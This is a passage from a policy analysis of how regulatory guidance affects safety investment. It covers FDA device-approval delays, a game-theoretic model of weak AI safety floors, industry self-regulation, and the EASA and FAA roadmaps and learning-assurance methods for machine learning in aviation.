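The delay does not seem to come from reviewers needing time to understand a new technology. Stern tested this explanation with heart and circulatory devices, because the FDA sometimes gives a familiar technology a new product code when its design changes. Implantable defibrillators, for example, had been on the market for years when some newer designs received a separate code. If unfamiliar technology caused the delay, the first device in such a code should have moved through review quickly, but being first in a product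 code still added 5.3 to 7.2 months. Stern found no detectable delay from being the first device of its general kind.

However, this test included only eight general kinds of device, so the estimate for new technology is too imprecise to rule out a delay of several months.

Stern's preferred explanation is uncertainty about what an application should contain and how the FDA will judge it. She cites Acorn Cardiovascular, which made a device to shrink enlarged hearts and believed in 2002 that it was close to approval. The FDA recommended a much larger trial, which took three more years and cost the company $30 million.

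To test this explanation, Stern looked at four guidance documents that the FDA published between 2008 and 2010. They set out how the agency would evaluate nine types of high-risk heart and circulatory device. The table shows average approval times, not adjusted for other differences.

| Devices covered | Guidance published | Months to approval before | Months to approval after | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
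| Drug-eluting stents | March 2008 | 15.4 | 8.8 | 9 |
| Catheter ablation devices | August 2008 | 14.3 | 9.4 | 7 |
| Heart valves | January 2010 | 11.8 | 9.0 | 6 |
| Other stents used in blood vessels | April 2010 | 13.5 | 8.0 | 42 |

In a simple comparison that adjusted for firm, year and other factors, applications took about 10 months less after guidance than before it. But the FDA may have chosen to write guidance for devices that were going to move faster anyway. Stern therefore matched each application with two similar ones for devices that never received guidance. Her most cautious estimate was a fall of 6.1 months, or about 41%.

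The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. Only 15 of the 64 applications came after guidance. The FDA also published each document after it had approved several similar devices, so its reviewers might have become quicker even without the guidance. Slow applications may also be missing. Stern ended her main sample in 2007 to avoid counting only the fastest recent approvals, but the test of guidance from 2008 onwards had to use later applications, and any still under review when she collected the data would not have appeared.

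Her data also do not separate the time the FDA spent reviewing from the time companies spent answering its questions. The journal version, *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty* (Stern, 2017), reports the same 7.2-month delay for pioneers and again finds that published guidelines shortened approval times.

Approval is still slow enough for such savings to matter. The investment bank BTIG found that the average premarket approval took nearly 599 days in the first half of 2026, up from about 402 the year before, partly because of a few unusually slow cases (MedTech Dive, 2026). The average in Stern's sample was about 550 days.

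### Why followers benefit

The FDA's guidance on drug-eluting stents helped the firms that came later. The first maker applied in 2002, and by the time the FDA published the guidance in 2008, five such stents had gone through or entered the process. Their makers had dealt with the uncertainty at their own expense, and the FDA had presumably learned from their applications what to ask for. Later firms could read this in the guidance instead of paying to find it out themselves.

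Each firm therefore has a reason to let a rival go first. Suppose two avionics makers face the choice described earlier, with m at 0.8. A firm that starts early pays 13.5. If only one starts, the other can copy the accepted method later for 8. If neither starts, both pay 17.5. Each firm would rather start than have neither do so, but would much prefer that the other start. In the equilibrium where neither can predict the other's choice, each starts with a probability of about 0.42, so about a third of the time neither does. Joint research projects can reduce this problem because the participants share the cost and the results.

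Pioneers get benefits in return, including several years without a direct competitor, but small firms may find it harder to survive the delay that comes first. Among heart and circulatory devices, Stern found that small independent companies made up between 7% and 17% of pioneers and between 14% and 23% of followers, depending on how she defined such companies. The difference fits her explanation, but it was at best borderline statistically significant.

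Stern suggests that the FDA could publish guidance earlier and that companies could help it develop evaluation standards before they apply. Earlier guidance would benefit more firms, but the FDA would choose tests with less experience of the product.

Her six-month saving doesn't estimate the effect of a roadmap, because in the four guidance documents the FDA told applicants how it would judge particular products that it already knew well. Roadmaps usually appear before the first approval and list unsolved problems, so they change m little. A regulator that promises later guidance in a roadmap may even encourage firms to wait for it. EASA's concept paper is closer to the FDA documents, but it covers many kinds of system.

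Stern also measured approval speed, not safety investment. Guidance might shorten a review because firms do more of the right tests before they apply, which would raise spending, or because they stop doing unnecessary tests, which would lower it.

### How a weak safety requirement can backfire

Several companies may contribute to the safety of one product, and a requirement on one of them can change what the others do. In AI, one company often trains a general-purpose model and another adapts it for a use such as medical screening. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to show that a low safety requirement on the second company alone can make the final product less safe.

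Their model has a regulator, a "generalist" that builds the basic technology and one or more "specialists" that adapt it. In the simplest version there is one specialist, and the two firms decide only how safe to make the product. They move in this order:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for one or both firms.
2. The firms agree how to share the revenue.
3. The generalist builds the technology to a level of safety that it chooses.
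4. The specialist can add more safety and must reach its own floor.
5. The firms sell the product and divide revenue that rises in proportion to its final safety.

If either firm walks away, both earn nothing. Each firm's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds, so large improvements cost disproportionately more than small ones.

Suppose that revenue equals the final level of safety, the two firms split the revenue equally, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. With no regulation, each firm adds 0.25, and the product's safety reaches 0.5. Each firm receives 0.25 in revenue, spends 0.0625 and keeps 0.1875.

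Now the regulator requires the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.49. The generalist can then choose to add no safety, because the specialist must supply the whole 0.49 in order to sell. The specialist receives 0.245 and spends 0.2401, so it still makes a small profit by taking part. The generalist keeps 0.245 without doing any safety work, a larger profit than before. The product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49. Without the floor, adding nothing would have halved the generalist's revenue, because the specialist would still have added only 0.25.

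A lower floor can do more harm. On the same assumptions, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 leads the generalist to stop its safety work, and the product then only just meets the floor. A floor slightly above 0.375 would reduce safety by about a quarter.

The worked example in the paper uses the same floor of 0.49 but lets the firms bargain over revenue. The generalist gets about 88% of it, and safety again falls to 0.49. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this simple version, where costs rise with the square of the safety added, there is always some floor below the unregulated level that backfires, as long as both firms receive part of the revenue. They also show that a floor at or above the unregulated level cannot backfire.

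If the regulator instead sets a floor of 0.5 for the generalist and 1 for the specialist, safety doubles to 1 and each firm earns 0.25, more than it did without regulation. The firms could not reach this outcome through a promise alone, because once the generalist had built to 0.5, the specialist would earn more by stopping at 0.75. A binding rule prevents this, which may be one reason some companies ask for regulation.

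Laufer and colleagues also ran 49,686 simulated games in which firms chose both performance and safety. Weak safety floors aimed mainly at the specialist backfired in these games too. But the simulations contain no data from real companies, and the firms' work is more interchangeable in them than it often is in practice. For example, a company that adapts an AI model for hospitals may be unable to remove a dangerous behaviour learned in the original training. The simulated generalist also has no reputation to protect and no legal liability of its own.

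All floors in the model are binding, so a specialist that falls short cannot sell its product. The argument applies to a voluntary floor only if the specialist has another strong reason to meet it, such as customers who insist on it or an agency whose approval it needs. The generalist must also expect the specialist to comply, and must feel less pressure to do safety work itself. Medical AI could meet these conditions, because the device maker needs the FDA's approval and the supplier of a general-purpose model does not.

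Partial compliance could produce less safety than full compliance. Laufer and colleagues do not analyse this case, but their formulas extend to it. Suppose the generalist thinks there is an even chance that the specialist will follow a voluntary safety floor of 0.49. The generalist then does best to add 0.125, half of what it would add with no floor. The product's safety reaches 0.49 if the specialist follows the floor and 0.375 if it does not. The average is about 0.43, lower than under a binding floor at the same level.

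### Self-regulation to forestall stricter rules

Firms can also spend money on safety to make a rule less likely. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) set out the theory in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. People who want stricter rules have to spend time and money organising and lobbying for them. If firms improve their conduct enough beforehand, the remaining gain from a new law may no longer be worth the effort. The firms avoid the law by doing more than they otherwise would have, though usually less than the law would have required.

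Maxwell and colleagues tested the theory with data on toxic chemical releases. They used growth in conservation group membership as a sign that regulation was becoming more likely, and found that this growth led firms to reduce their releases. But rising membership might also mean that customers and neighbours had begun to complain, and a firm could respond to those complaints without thinking about legislation.

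The threat of legislation can also bring firms to negotiate. In *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, Segerson and Miceli (1997) modelled voluntary agreements that polluters make with regulators because a law might otherwise follow.

The investment model can include this motive by letting firms influence p, the chance of a rule. Suppose every firm in an industry spends 3 on a modest voluntary programme, and together they reduce p from 0.7 to 0.5. Each firm's expected cost is then 3 + 0.5 × 25, or 15.5, compared with 17.5 for waiting and 18.75 for preparing early when the fit is uncertain. Once the regulator names a method and m rises to 0.8, preparing early costs 13.5 and becomes the better choice. A specific document may therefore lead firms to prepare for a rule instead of trying to avoid it.

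Firms may struggle to organise such a programme. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, examined the free-rider problem that arises when the threat applies to a whole industry. In the example, a firm that stays out while its competitors pay has an expected cost of 12.5. If there are ten firms and each lowers p by 0.02, a firm that joins spends 3 and gains 0.5 from its own contribution. A trade association could help by making members' participation visible, but it cannot easily force them to pay.

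The main objection to self-regulation is that it may prevent a rule that would have protected people better. Maxwell and colleagues identified conditions under which self-regulation leaves some people better off and nobody worse off, once the costs of influencing policy are included. Those conditions may not hold if a regulator can decide how hard to press for legislation. Early restraint by firms can make the problem look less urgent, so the regulator presses less hard. The threat of legislation is then weaker, and the regulator may have to settle for a softer agreement than it could have obtained before.

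Some experimental evidence supports the first part of this argument. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* describes experiments in which voters, activists and government officials learned about voluntary environmental programmes run by companies. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

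Aircraft and device makers have less to gain from this strategy because they would need approval even if no new rule appeared. It suits developers of general-purpose AI better. A developer trying to prevent a law would favour public commitments that its competitors also sign, since legislators and voters notice these. A developer that expected a law anyway would have more reason to pay for detailed test records, even if few outsiders would read them.

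## Did the aviation roadmaps draw industry into assurance research?

Aircraft and avionics makers were already studying how to assure machine learning when EASA published its first roadmap in February 2020, so it cannot have started that work. The roadmap probably led to some publicly funded research, and EASA's later concept papers have changed what applicants must do. The FAA published its roadmap in July 2024, after its advisers had asked for one twice on industry's behalf, and its effects are harder to find. The main evidence is start dates, project descriptions and engineers' public statements.

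### The traceability gap

Engineers develop aircraft software from the top down. They start with what the aircraft must do, derive requirements for each system and then for each piece of hardware or software, and finally write the code. At every step they show that the lower requirements follow from the higher ones and cover them completely. A reviewer can check which requirement any line of code serves, and code that serves none may do something nobody intended.

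A trained neural network has no such chain. Engineers specify what the network should do and supply examples, and training sets the weights. The FAA describes the links as broken because a designer cannot derive a requirement for each weight or show that the weights together cover the requirement above them. Collins Aerospace (2023) likewise said in a presentation on certification that neither the neurons and weights nor the individual lines of code represent design choices traceable to a specific requirement.

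In *Roadmap to AI/ML in Aviation at the FAA*, Pham (2023), the agency's chief scientific adviser on machine learning, explained what reviewers can check with the current software standard, DO-178C. They can check that the code running a neural network does its arithmetic correctly, but not that the network's weights satisfy the functional requirements. Pham's example was a few lines of code that multiply inputs by weights, add up the results and repeat this for each layer. The code would look the same for a well-trained network and a useless one, since only the weights differ.

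Testing has a similar weakness. Engineers normally measure how much of a program their tests have exercised, because untested code may hide unwanted behaviour. But every input exercises all the neurons in a network to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out. That score doesn't show whether the training data were adequate or how the network will respond to unfamiliar inputs.

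EASA identified the same problem in 2020. It proposed looking for evidence in the data, the training and the verification of the finished model, and called this approach learning assurance.

### Design assurance levels

The gap matters more for some functions than for others. Engineers assign each function a design assurance level from A to E based on what would happen if it failed or malfunctioned. The level determines how rigorous the development evidence must be.

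| Level | Worst failure | Typical effect |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, usually with many deaths |
| B | Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people |
| C | Major | A significant loss of safety margin or much more work for the crew |
| D | Minor | A slight loss of safety margin or a little more work for the crew |
| E | No safety effect | None |

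The level also depends on the type of operation. The FAA suggests that level D may be enough for some systems on small drones even if a failure could cause loss of control, because society accepts more risk there than in scheduled passenger flights.

The FAA encourages companies to gain experience with less critical functions first. EASA will initially accept no machine learning in components at the most critical levels, A and B, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, and a neural network isn't assigned a lower level just because it is a small part of a larger system. Firms can therefore seek early approval only for functions whose failure would do limited harm. Research on the higher levels, which fully autonomous passenger flight would presumably require, will take much longer to pay off.

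### EASA's timetable and what happened

EASA set up an internal task force on AI in October 2018 and published its roadmap 16 months later. It asked firms mainly to cooperate and assigned most of the listed actions to itself. It planned to train its staff, sign partnerships with industry, map existing research and identify the gaps. It would then follow the relevant projects and "promote or launch the missing ones".

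The technical programme had four parts. The first was an analysis of whether an application met the EU's ethical guidelines, including those on human oversight. The second was learning assurance. The third was explainability, which means giving people an understandable account of how a system reached its output. The fourth was a set of precautions for systems that nobody fully understands, such as a monitor that switches to a conventional backup.

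EASA also sorted AI applications into three levels by the role of the human. These levels are separate from the design assurance levels. A Level 1 system assists a person, a Level 2 system works with a person, and a Level 3 system acts more autonomously. The table compares the dates in the roadmap with events.

| Milestone | Date given in 2020 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First guidance for Level 1 | 2021 | Published in December 2021 |
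| First guidance for Level 2 | 2022 | Published in March 2024 |
| First guidance for Level 3 | 2024 | Draft published in June 2026 |
| First approvals, as industry expected | 2025 | No product publicly confirmed by September 2026 |
| Final guidance for Levels 1 and 2 | 2026 | Proposed specifications still awaiting EASA's responses to comments in September 2026 |
| Final guidance for Level 3 | 2028 | Not yet due |

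EASA met its first deadline with *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications*, a 174-page concept paper, but missed the deadlines for the later documents. Pham dates a version of the Level 2 guidance to February 2023, so that delay was less serious than it looks. Firms that wanted to build Level 3 systems had nothing comparable until 2026, which gave them a reason to wait.

EASA took its expected approval dates from manufacturers' development plans, which were for single-pilot airliners in 2030 and autonomous ones from 2035. It then wrote that its own documents should match industry's plans as far as possible. The timetable is therefore poor evidence that EASA set the pace for industry.

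### What regulators have approved

The clearest approval on record is for a method of showing compliance. The FAA and Collins Aerospace agreed on how the company could show that its small neural network for recommending cruising altitudes met existing requirements, and the FAA approved the agreement as an issue paper. The paper covers several of the technical standard orders under which the FAA approves equipment. The approval does not establish that any aircraft uses the network in service.

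Bezzecchi and colleagues reported that several aircraft and equipment makers had applied to EASA, and they expected Europe's first formal approvals to follow by the end of 2025. But in a September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA named no approved product and described help for pilots as one of the uses that the industry was "already" exploring.

That same month, Ryan reported from EASA's conference in Cologne that the agency had chosen 10 AI systems from 50 submissions to compete for prizes. One was Kairós Aeroespacial's decision aid for pilots. A product does not need certification to enter such a competition, and several finalists were tools for use on the ground.

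Daedalean, the Swiss company whose landing system EASA had studied, seemed to be among the firms closest to approval. Warwick reported in *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use* that Daedalean and the US manufacturer Avidyne expected by early 2025 to certify a camera-based system for spotting other aircraft. In *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification*, Warwick called the product a modest beginning, since it would only assist a single pilot in a light aircraft. It is unclear whether either agency ever certified it.

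The FAA notes that the latest standards for collision avoidance equipment use risk models that engineers developed with machine learning, instead of rules written for particular scenarios. If those models count as AI, aviation had accepted AI before the FAA published its roadmap. However, their acceptance does little to solve the problem of assuring a neural network that recognises objects in camera images.

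### Research that was already under way in 2020

EASA cited a large assurance project, DEEL (Dependable and Explainable Learning), in its first roadmap. DEEL brought companies and laboratories together to develop AI that engineers could certify for critical systems. The roadmap gives its budget as €30 million over five years. The partners included Airbus, Thales, Safran, the car maker Renault, the car parts supplier Continental and the French railway company SNCF. Research organisations in Quebec also took part.

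DEEL began before the roadmap appeared, so the roadmap cannot have caused it. Its membership is further evidence against EASA's influence, because car and train makers joined alongside aircraft makers even though EASA has no authority over cars or trains. The members presumably shared a technical problem that they would have wanted to solve anyway. Some may still have joined because they expected regulators to ask for assurance evidence eventually.

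American industry had also started assurance research. *AFE 87* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020) reports a study of machine learning certification at the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI), a research organisation based at Texas A&M University. Matthew Carrico of Collins Aerospace chaired the project. The report is dated 7 May 2020, about three months after EASA's roadmap, so a joint industry study of this kind almost certainly began before the roadmap was published.

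The questions in the two documents were very similar. AVSI asked how an applicant could show that a system worked in all foreseeable conditions, how to tell whether training data were correct and complete, when a model needed retraining, and whether a monitor could supervise any machine learning system. EASA planned to work on all four subjects. Neither group is likely to have copied the other in so short a time, so both were probably responding to difficulties that any engineer would meet when trying to certify a neural network.

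The committee writing the joint industry standard also existed before the roadmap. EASA wrote in the roadmap that it was already a member and that it saw the committee as a way to make progress on all four parts of its programme.

Public money for AI was also growing for other reasons. The European Commission planned to invest €1 billion a year, on top of the €2.6 billion it had allocated under its previous research programme. The EU's air traffic research programme, SESAR, had several machine learning projects by 2020, including one to predict aircraft trajectories and one to recognise controllers' speech. These projects mostly tested whether machine learning could do a useful job, so they are better described as product research than assurance research.

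### EASA's partnership contracts

EASA signed its first innovation partnership contracts for AI in 2019. These contracts let a company discuss a new product with the agency at the concept stage, long before applying for certification. The company gets advice on what it will eventually have to prove, while EASA sees the technology early and can check its rules for gaps.

EASA said openly that it needed the contracts because its staff did not develop AI themselves, and it feared a "knowledge asymmetry" between them and industry experts. Through the contracts, its staff learned from the companies.

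The effect on a company probably depended on its experience. A large manufacturer knows how certification works and has its own specialists. EASA expected the contracts to be particularly useful to new entrants, which might not know aviation's approach to safety. A start-up that learned in its first year that it would have to document its training data could have organised its work very differently. Any such steering would have come from the contract and the conversations under it, which began before the roadmap.

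EASA's documents also drew on what the companies learned. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists partnership contracts, other cooperation agreements, the first certification applications and newer SESAR projects among the sources of EASA's guidance. Descriptions of the contracts give no budgets, so they don't show whether the contracts led firms to spend more or only to share work they had already paid for.

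### MLEAP

Of the European research projects, MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval) is the one the roadmap most plausibly helped to start. Horizon Europe, which funded it, began in 2021. By then, EASA had promised to identify research gaps and launch projects to fill them, and MLEAP addressed questions that EASA's own guidance had raised.

The project looked for practical methods and tools in three areas:

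- **Generalisation** is a model's ability to perform well on data it did not see in training. One of EASA's objectives requires applicants to put a numerical limit on how much worse the model may do on new data.
- **Completeness and representativeness** concern whether the data cover all the conditions the system will meet, and in realistic proportions. A landing system trained mostly in clear weather would fail this test.
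- **Robustness** means that small changes in the input, such as a little noise in a camera image, do not produce large errors.

The generalisation work is the clearest example of how a regulator can create demand for research. Mathematicians can derive limits on a model's error, but for large neural networks these limits are often too loose to be useful. An applicant that had to meet EASA's objective would need better methods, and Bezzecchi and colleagues describe MLEAP as investigating practical ways to meet it. MLEAP also assessed whether it was feasible to use existing verification tools.

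EASA's 2026 paper calls the three topics central to making AI assurance practicable, but reports no results for the methods. Public money funded the project, so the project is weak evidence of private investment.

### How the FAA came to write a roadmap

The FAA's advisory committee first recommended a roadmap in spring 2022. The agency responded by pointing to its work with NASA on a long-term plan for testing autonomous aircraft. The committee's aircraft safety subcommittee replied that autonomy and machine learning are different subjects, since engineers can build an autonomous aircraft with conventional software and can use machine learning in a system that only advises a pilot.

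The subcommittee then repeated its request in more detail, asking in what order the FAA would issue guidance on systems of different criticality, different kinds of training data, and updates to models the agency had already approved. It explained that firms were reluctant to put machine learning into new products because certification was so uncertain.

Pham said the 2023 work aimed to produce a roadmap that would "encourage industry to engage in innovative AI/ML". The FAA therefore meant to influence firms, although it hoped for new products as much as safety research. Pham's schedule ended in October 2023, about nine months before the roadmap came out.

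The finished document has seven principles. The FAA intends to use existing rules where they are adequate and to address only safety. It treats AI as a tool for which the designer remains responsible, and distinguishes models that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in service. It wants to proceed project by project, start with low-risk uses and rely on industry standards where it can.

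Manufacturers were probably already familiar with most of these ideas. The Aerospace Industries Association also favours starting with low-risk uses, separating fixed models from those that keep learning, and adding new rules only where there are gaps. Its statement is undated, so it could have influenced the FAA's roadmap or been influenced by it. The FAA discussed drafts with industry in October 2023 and March 2024, so the shared ideas likely have a common origin.

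### The FAA's research plan and missed milestones

The FAA wrote in the roadmap that focused research on assuring AI in safety-critical aviation was limited. It planned to compare training methods by the end of 2024. By the end of 2025, it wanted to collect examples of unexpected behaviour in trained systems, assess tests that treat the model as a black box, and study monitors that check a system in operation. A review of numerical methods for analysing trained models was due by mid-2026.

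Some of this research continued earlier work. The FAA and NASA had been developing an alternative approach called the Overarching Properties, which NASA described in a 2022 publication. An applicant using it argues that the specification captures what the system should do, that the system does it, and that anything else the system does is harmless. The FAA considers the last point the hardest to show for AI. A 2024 NASA report lists the evidence that certification might require for fixed neural networks. The US study of airborne machine learning that began in 2021 was also almost complete.

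The FAA had also worked with individual companies. Aviation Week's *FAA, Daedalean Study Machine-Learning In Avionics* describes flight tests that the FAA and Daedalean conducted together to help shape certification requirements, using a landing guidance system based on neural networks.

The FAA's policy documents seem to have fallen behind schedule. Besides the policy statement on disclosing the use of AI, the agency planned to draft a memo in late 2024 listing points for it to discuss with an applicant. Neither appears to have been published by late 2026, though applicants may have seen drafts. The FAA also planned to update the roadmap periodically, but the first version appears to be the only one. The delay may be partly due to the change of administration in January 2025, when the new president revoked the executive order that the roadmap cites.

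Work continued without the policy statement. The FAA held another technical exchange with industry in August 2025, where SAE International and EUROCAE presented their draft standard, limited to level C and below. A month later, the FAA published its *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025), which covers automation in general and names AI as one of several technologies behind its growth. Companies could also keep negotiating issue papers, a procedure that long predated the roadmap. For a firm with a product ready to certify, these negotiations probably mattered more than the missing policy statement.

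### What Collins Aerospace was paying for

The Collins cruising altitude project is one of the clearest examples of private safety investment in this field. Kyle Ford, a Collins engineer, discussed it at an industry conference in late 2025. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) reports that Ford said the function was not a new capability and that the company wanted to test the path to certification. Collins worked with the FAA for more than a year.

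Collins already had an algorithm for the calculation, but the network needed much less computing power. The larger benefit was presumably what Collins learned about getting later networks approved. The company chose a level D function, where the pilot could always ignore the advice.

The project matches the FAA roadmap's advice to start small, but that does not prove the roadmap prompted it. In July 2024 the FAA was already working on issue papers with companies that wanted to use AI in avionics, and Collins had led the AVSI study four years earlier. The FAA could equally have based its advice on projects like this one.

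Other companies at the conference described work that followed from their products. Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby Aviation, which is developing air taxis, said that its automated flight system used machine learning only for navigation without GPS, obstacle detection and terrain awareness, and conventional methods elsewhere. The company had to prove that its training data covered the weather, lighting and geometry the aircraft would meet, which Durand considered difficult but manageable.

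Jon Damush, the head of the avionics maker uAvionix, recalled that engineers at Iris Automation had flown more than 17,000 encounters between aircraft to train a collision-avoidance system. A firm needs such data to make the product work, so the flights would have been worthwhile without a roadmap, though the recordings may later serve as safety evidence.

### Did the roadmaps start, redirect or record the work?

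Industry's most direct assessment of the early roadmaps was negative. In the request that Pham quoted in 2023, the subcommittee called other regulators' roadmaps "vague, ambiguous, and not useful" to companies' business models. It was presumably referring mainly to EASA's, the best-known roadmap for AI in aviation at the time. The subcommittee had a reason to be harsh, because it was trying to persuade the FAA to write a better one. Still, its complaint that companies were holding back three years after EASA's first roadmap suggests that the roadmaps did not have a large effect on investment.

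The subcommittee wanted details so that firms would know which work would count, but the FAA only partly answered its questions. The agency said it would start with low-criticality systems, and thought that methods for the most critical ones might be possible in three to five years. It wrote that each updated version of a model would need its own safety assurance, but didn't explain how a company could do this efficiently. More than a year later, Durand still called safe updating "the next big question" and said that regulators and industry had to work out a mechanism together.

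A more favourable sign is that advisers asked for the roadmap twice, so they probably expected companies to pay attention to it. The Air Current welcomed the FAA's roadmap for clarifying the agency's position for industry, although it also thought the FAA had long since left leadership on AI to EASA. Another of the FAA's advisory groups, on human factors, was "delighted" with the principles, according to the FAA, and asked for a change to the wording about human-centred design. These reactions suggest that specialists read the document carefully, but they are not evidence that anyone hired an engineer or changed a test because of it.

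The strongest evidence of influence concerns EASA's concept papers. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA has used the papers' objectives as the basis for special conditions on real certification projects from several manufacturers and suppliers. These applicants have to produce evidence about their data and training in the form EASA wants, and may have to redo work they had organised differently. The roadmap contributed by committing EASA to write the papers.

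Judging by the available dates, the roadmaps mostly recorded research that companies and public laboratories had already begun. EASA then redirected part of that research through its concept papers, and probably added MLEAP. The evidence that the FAA's roadmap redirected research even modestly comes largely from low-criticality projects like the one at Collins, which may predate the roadmap. Either roadmap could have had a larger effect that companies kept private, such as doubling an assurance team. But the subcommittee described an industry that was waiting, and firms that had made such a change would have had good reason to mention it when they asked regulators for more guidance.

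## Has early aviation guidance locked in one assurance method?

In its first roadmap, published in February 2020, EASA proposed learning assurance, its term for assurance through control of data, training and verification. It has kept the idea at every later stage, up to the specifications it proposed in November 2025. This could be a sign of lock-in, but a regulator would also keep a method that worked.

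### How a method gets locked in

The economic historian Paul David made the idea famous in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), an article on why typists still use a keyboard layout from the 1870s. Typists learned the layout their employers owned, and employers bought machines that typists could already use, so each new user made it cheaper for the next to choose the same layout. Retraining was expensive, so the industry stayed with QWERTY even though, in David's view, a better layout was available by the 1930s.

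The economist W. Brian Arthur modeled the argument mathematically in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). His model assumes increasing returns, meaning that a technology becomes more valuable to each new user as more people adopt it. In his numerical example, the first adopter gains 10 from technology A or 4 from technology B. The gain from A rises by 1 for every ten people who adopt it, and the gain from B rises by 3. Everyone chooses A, because B has no adopters and still offers only 4. If the first 50 adopters had chosen B, the next would have gained 19 from it, compared with 15 from A after 50 adoptions of A.

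Arthur also considered adopters with different preferences. Suppose a firm values method B more than method A by an amount d, and each additional user of a method adds r to its value. The firm will still choose A once A's lead in users exceeds d/r. If d is 6 and r is 2, a lead of four users is enough. Arthur's real cases included American nuclear power, where almost all reactors descended from a design for navy submarines, although some engineers thought gas-cooled reactors would have been better if they had been developed equally.

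In safety assurance, a method becomes more useful as more firms adopt it, because adoption produces verification tools, trained staff and reviewers who have seen the method before. A regulator that names a method can give it a lead before anyone has used it, because firms then expect work on that method to count toward approval.

In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged David's account, arguing that the evidence for the rival keyboard was poor and that QWERTY might have survived because it was good enough. By the same reasoning, a method's survival is weak evidence of lock-in. A convincing case for lock-in would need evidence that learning assurance owes its position to an early choice, that switching has become costly, and that firms would be better off with another method even after paying to switch.

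### The W-shaped process, step by step

EASA worked out the details of learning assurance with the Swiss start-up Daedalean. Their first joint project ran from July 2019 to March 2020, starting seven months before EASA published the roadmap. It produced the report *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (CoDANN). EASA called it a first major step in defining learning assurance and predicted that its "W-shaped" development cycle would play a key role in approving machine learning.

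Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. They work down the left side from requirements to code, then up the right side as they test each level. A neural network needs a second V because engineers must check it after training and again after converting it to run on the aircraft's computer.

Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe the steps in the report on the second joint project, which ran from July 2020 to May 2021. Suppose a company wants a network that finds the runway in images from a camera on a small aircraft. The work would go roughly as follows:

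1. **Requirements.** Engineers decide what the system must do and in which conditions, such as locating a paved runway from 3 km away in daylight. Existing aviation standards already cover this step.
2. **Data management.** They collect and label images that match those conditions, then divide them into separate sets for training, validation and final testing.
3. **Learning process management.** Before training starts, they choose the types of network to try, the measure of error, the rule for selecting a winner, and the training software and hardware.
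4. **Model training.** They train several networks, compare them on the validation images and keep the best one.
5. **Learning process verification.** They run the chosen network on the test images, estimate how well it will do on new ones, and pass its failures to the engineers who assess the safety of the whole system.
6. **Model implementation.** They convert the network for the aircraft's computer, perhaps storing each weight with fewer digits to save memory.
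7. **Inference model verification and integration.** They check that the converted network still finds runways accurately, and that it runs fast enough on the aircraft's hardware.
8. **Independent data and learning verification.** A separate check confirms that the team used the data correctly throughout and that the images cover the required conditions.
9. **Requirements verification.** Engineers test the complete system against the requirements from step 1.

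The order of steps 4 and 5 matters because a team that compares many networks on the same test images may pick one that happens to suit those images. The network's score would then overstate how well it will perform in service. Cima and colleagues admit that the first report was misleading on this point, and they specify that the test images are not used to choose the network.

Even if a network makes no errors on n independent test images, engineers can conclude with 95% confidence only that its true error rate is below about 3/n. Ten thousand images would therefore support a claim of no more than about three errors in 10,000. Successive images from one landing are not independent, so the company would need far more than 10,000 of them to support the same claim.

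The calculation also assumes that the test images resemble what the aircraft will encounter. Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* describes a network from the second project that was trained to spot aircraft but mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. Its training images included the Robinson R66, a helicopter whose rotor pylon has a similar triangular shape. A test set without traffic cones would not have exposed the error.

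### From a joint project to a proposed rule

Daedalean had a commercial interest in the method because it was developing products that would need approval under it. It was already working with the avionics makers Honeywell and Avidyne to bring those products to market. The second report lists seven Daedalean staff and six EASA staff as authors, with one principal author from each side. Daedalean holds the copyright. The report's disclaimer rules out any expectation of future certification, so the company gained no formal advantage, but it did learn very early what EASA would want to see.

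EASA wrote its first concept paper while the second project was under way. According to Cima and colleagues, their discussions helped EASA's guidance draw on the experience of people building real products. The draft guidance used Daedalean's landing system as one of its worked examples.

Some of the same people stayed in charge of EASA's AI work. *EASA Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, a 2024 presentation by Guillaume Soudain, lists him as manager of the agency's AI programme and Xavier Henriquel as technical lead for AI assurance. Henriquel was also EASA's principal author on the second report. A team that has spent five years on one method would have to learn any replacement from the beginning.

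The table follows the idea through its main stages.

| Document | Writers | Treatment of learning assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Roadmap 1.0, February 2020 | EASA | Proposed as one of four building blocks |
| CoDANN, March 2020 | EASA and Daedalean | Developed into the W-shaped process |
| CoDANN II, 2021 | EASA and Daedalean | Extended to conversion and use on aircraft hardware |
| Concept paper, Issue 01, December 2021 | EASA | Turned into objectives for systems that assist people |
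| Concept paper, Issue 02, March 2024 | EASA | Refined, and extended to systems that work in a team with people |
| ED-324/ARP6983, draft of 2025 | Joint industry committee, with regulators and universities | Kept, along with the W-shaped process |
| NPA 2025-07, November 2025 | EASA | Carried into proposed specifications |
| Concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, June 2026 | EASA | Part of a wider framework that also covers other AI techniques |

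The guidance has consistently included separate datasets, control of the training process, tests on unseen data and a second check after conversion, and it has expanded to cover explainability and human factors. Roadmap 2.0 places learning assurance within a broader category called "AI assurance", alongside explainability and the recording of data in service.

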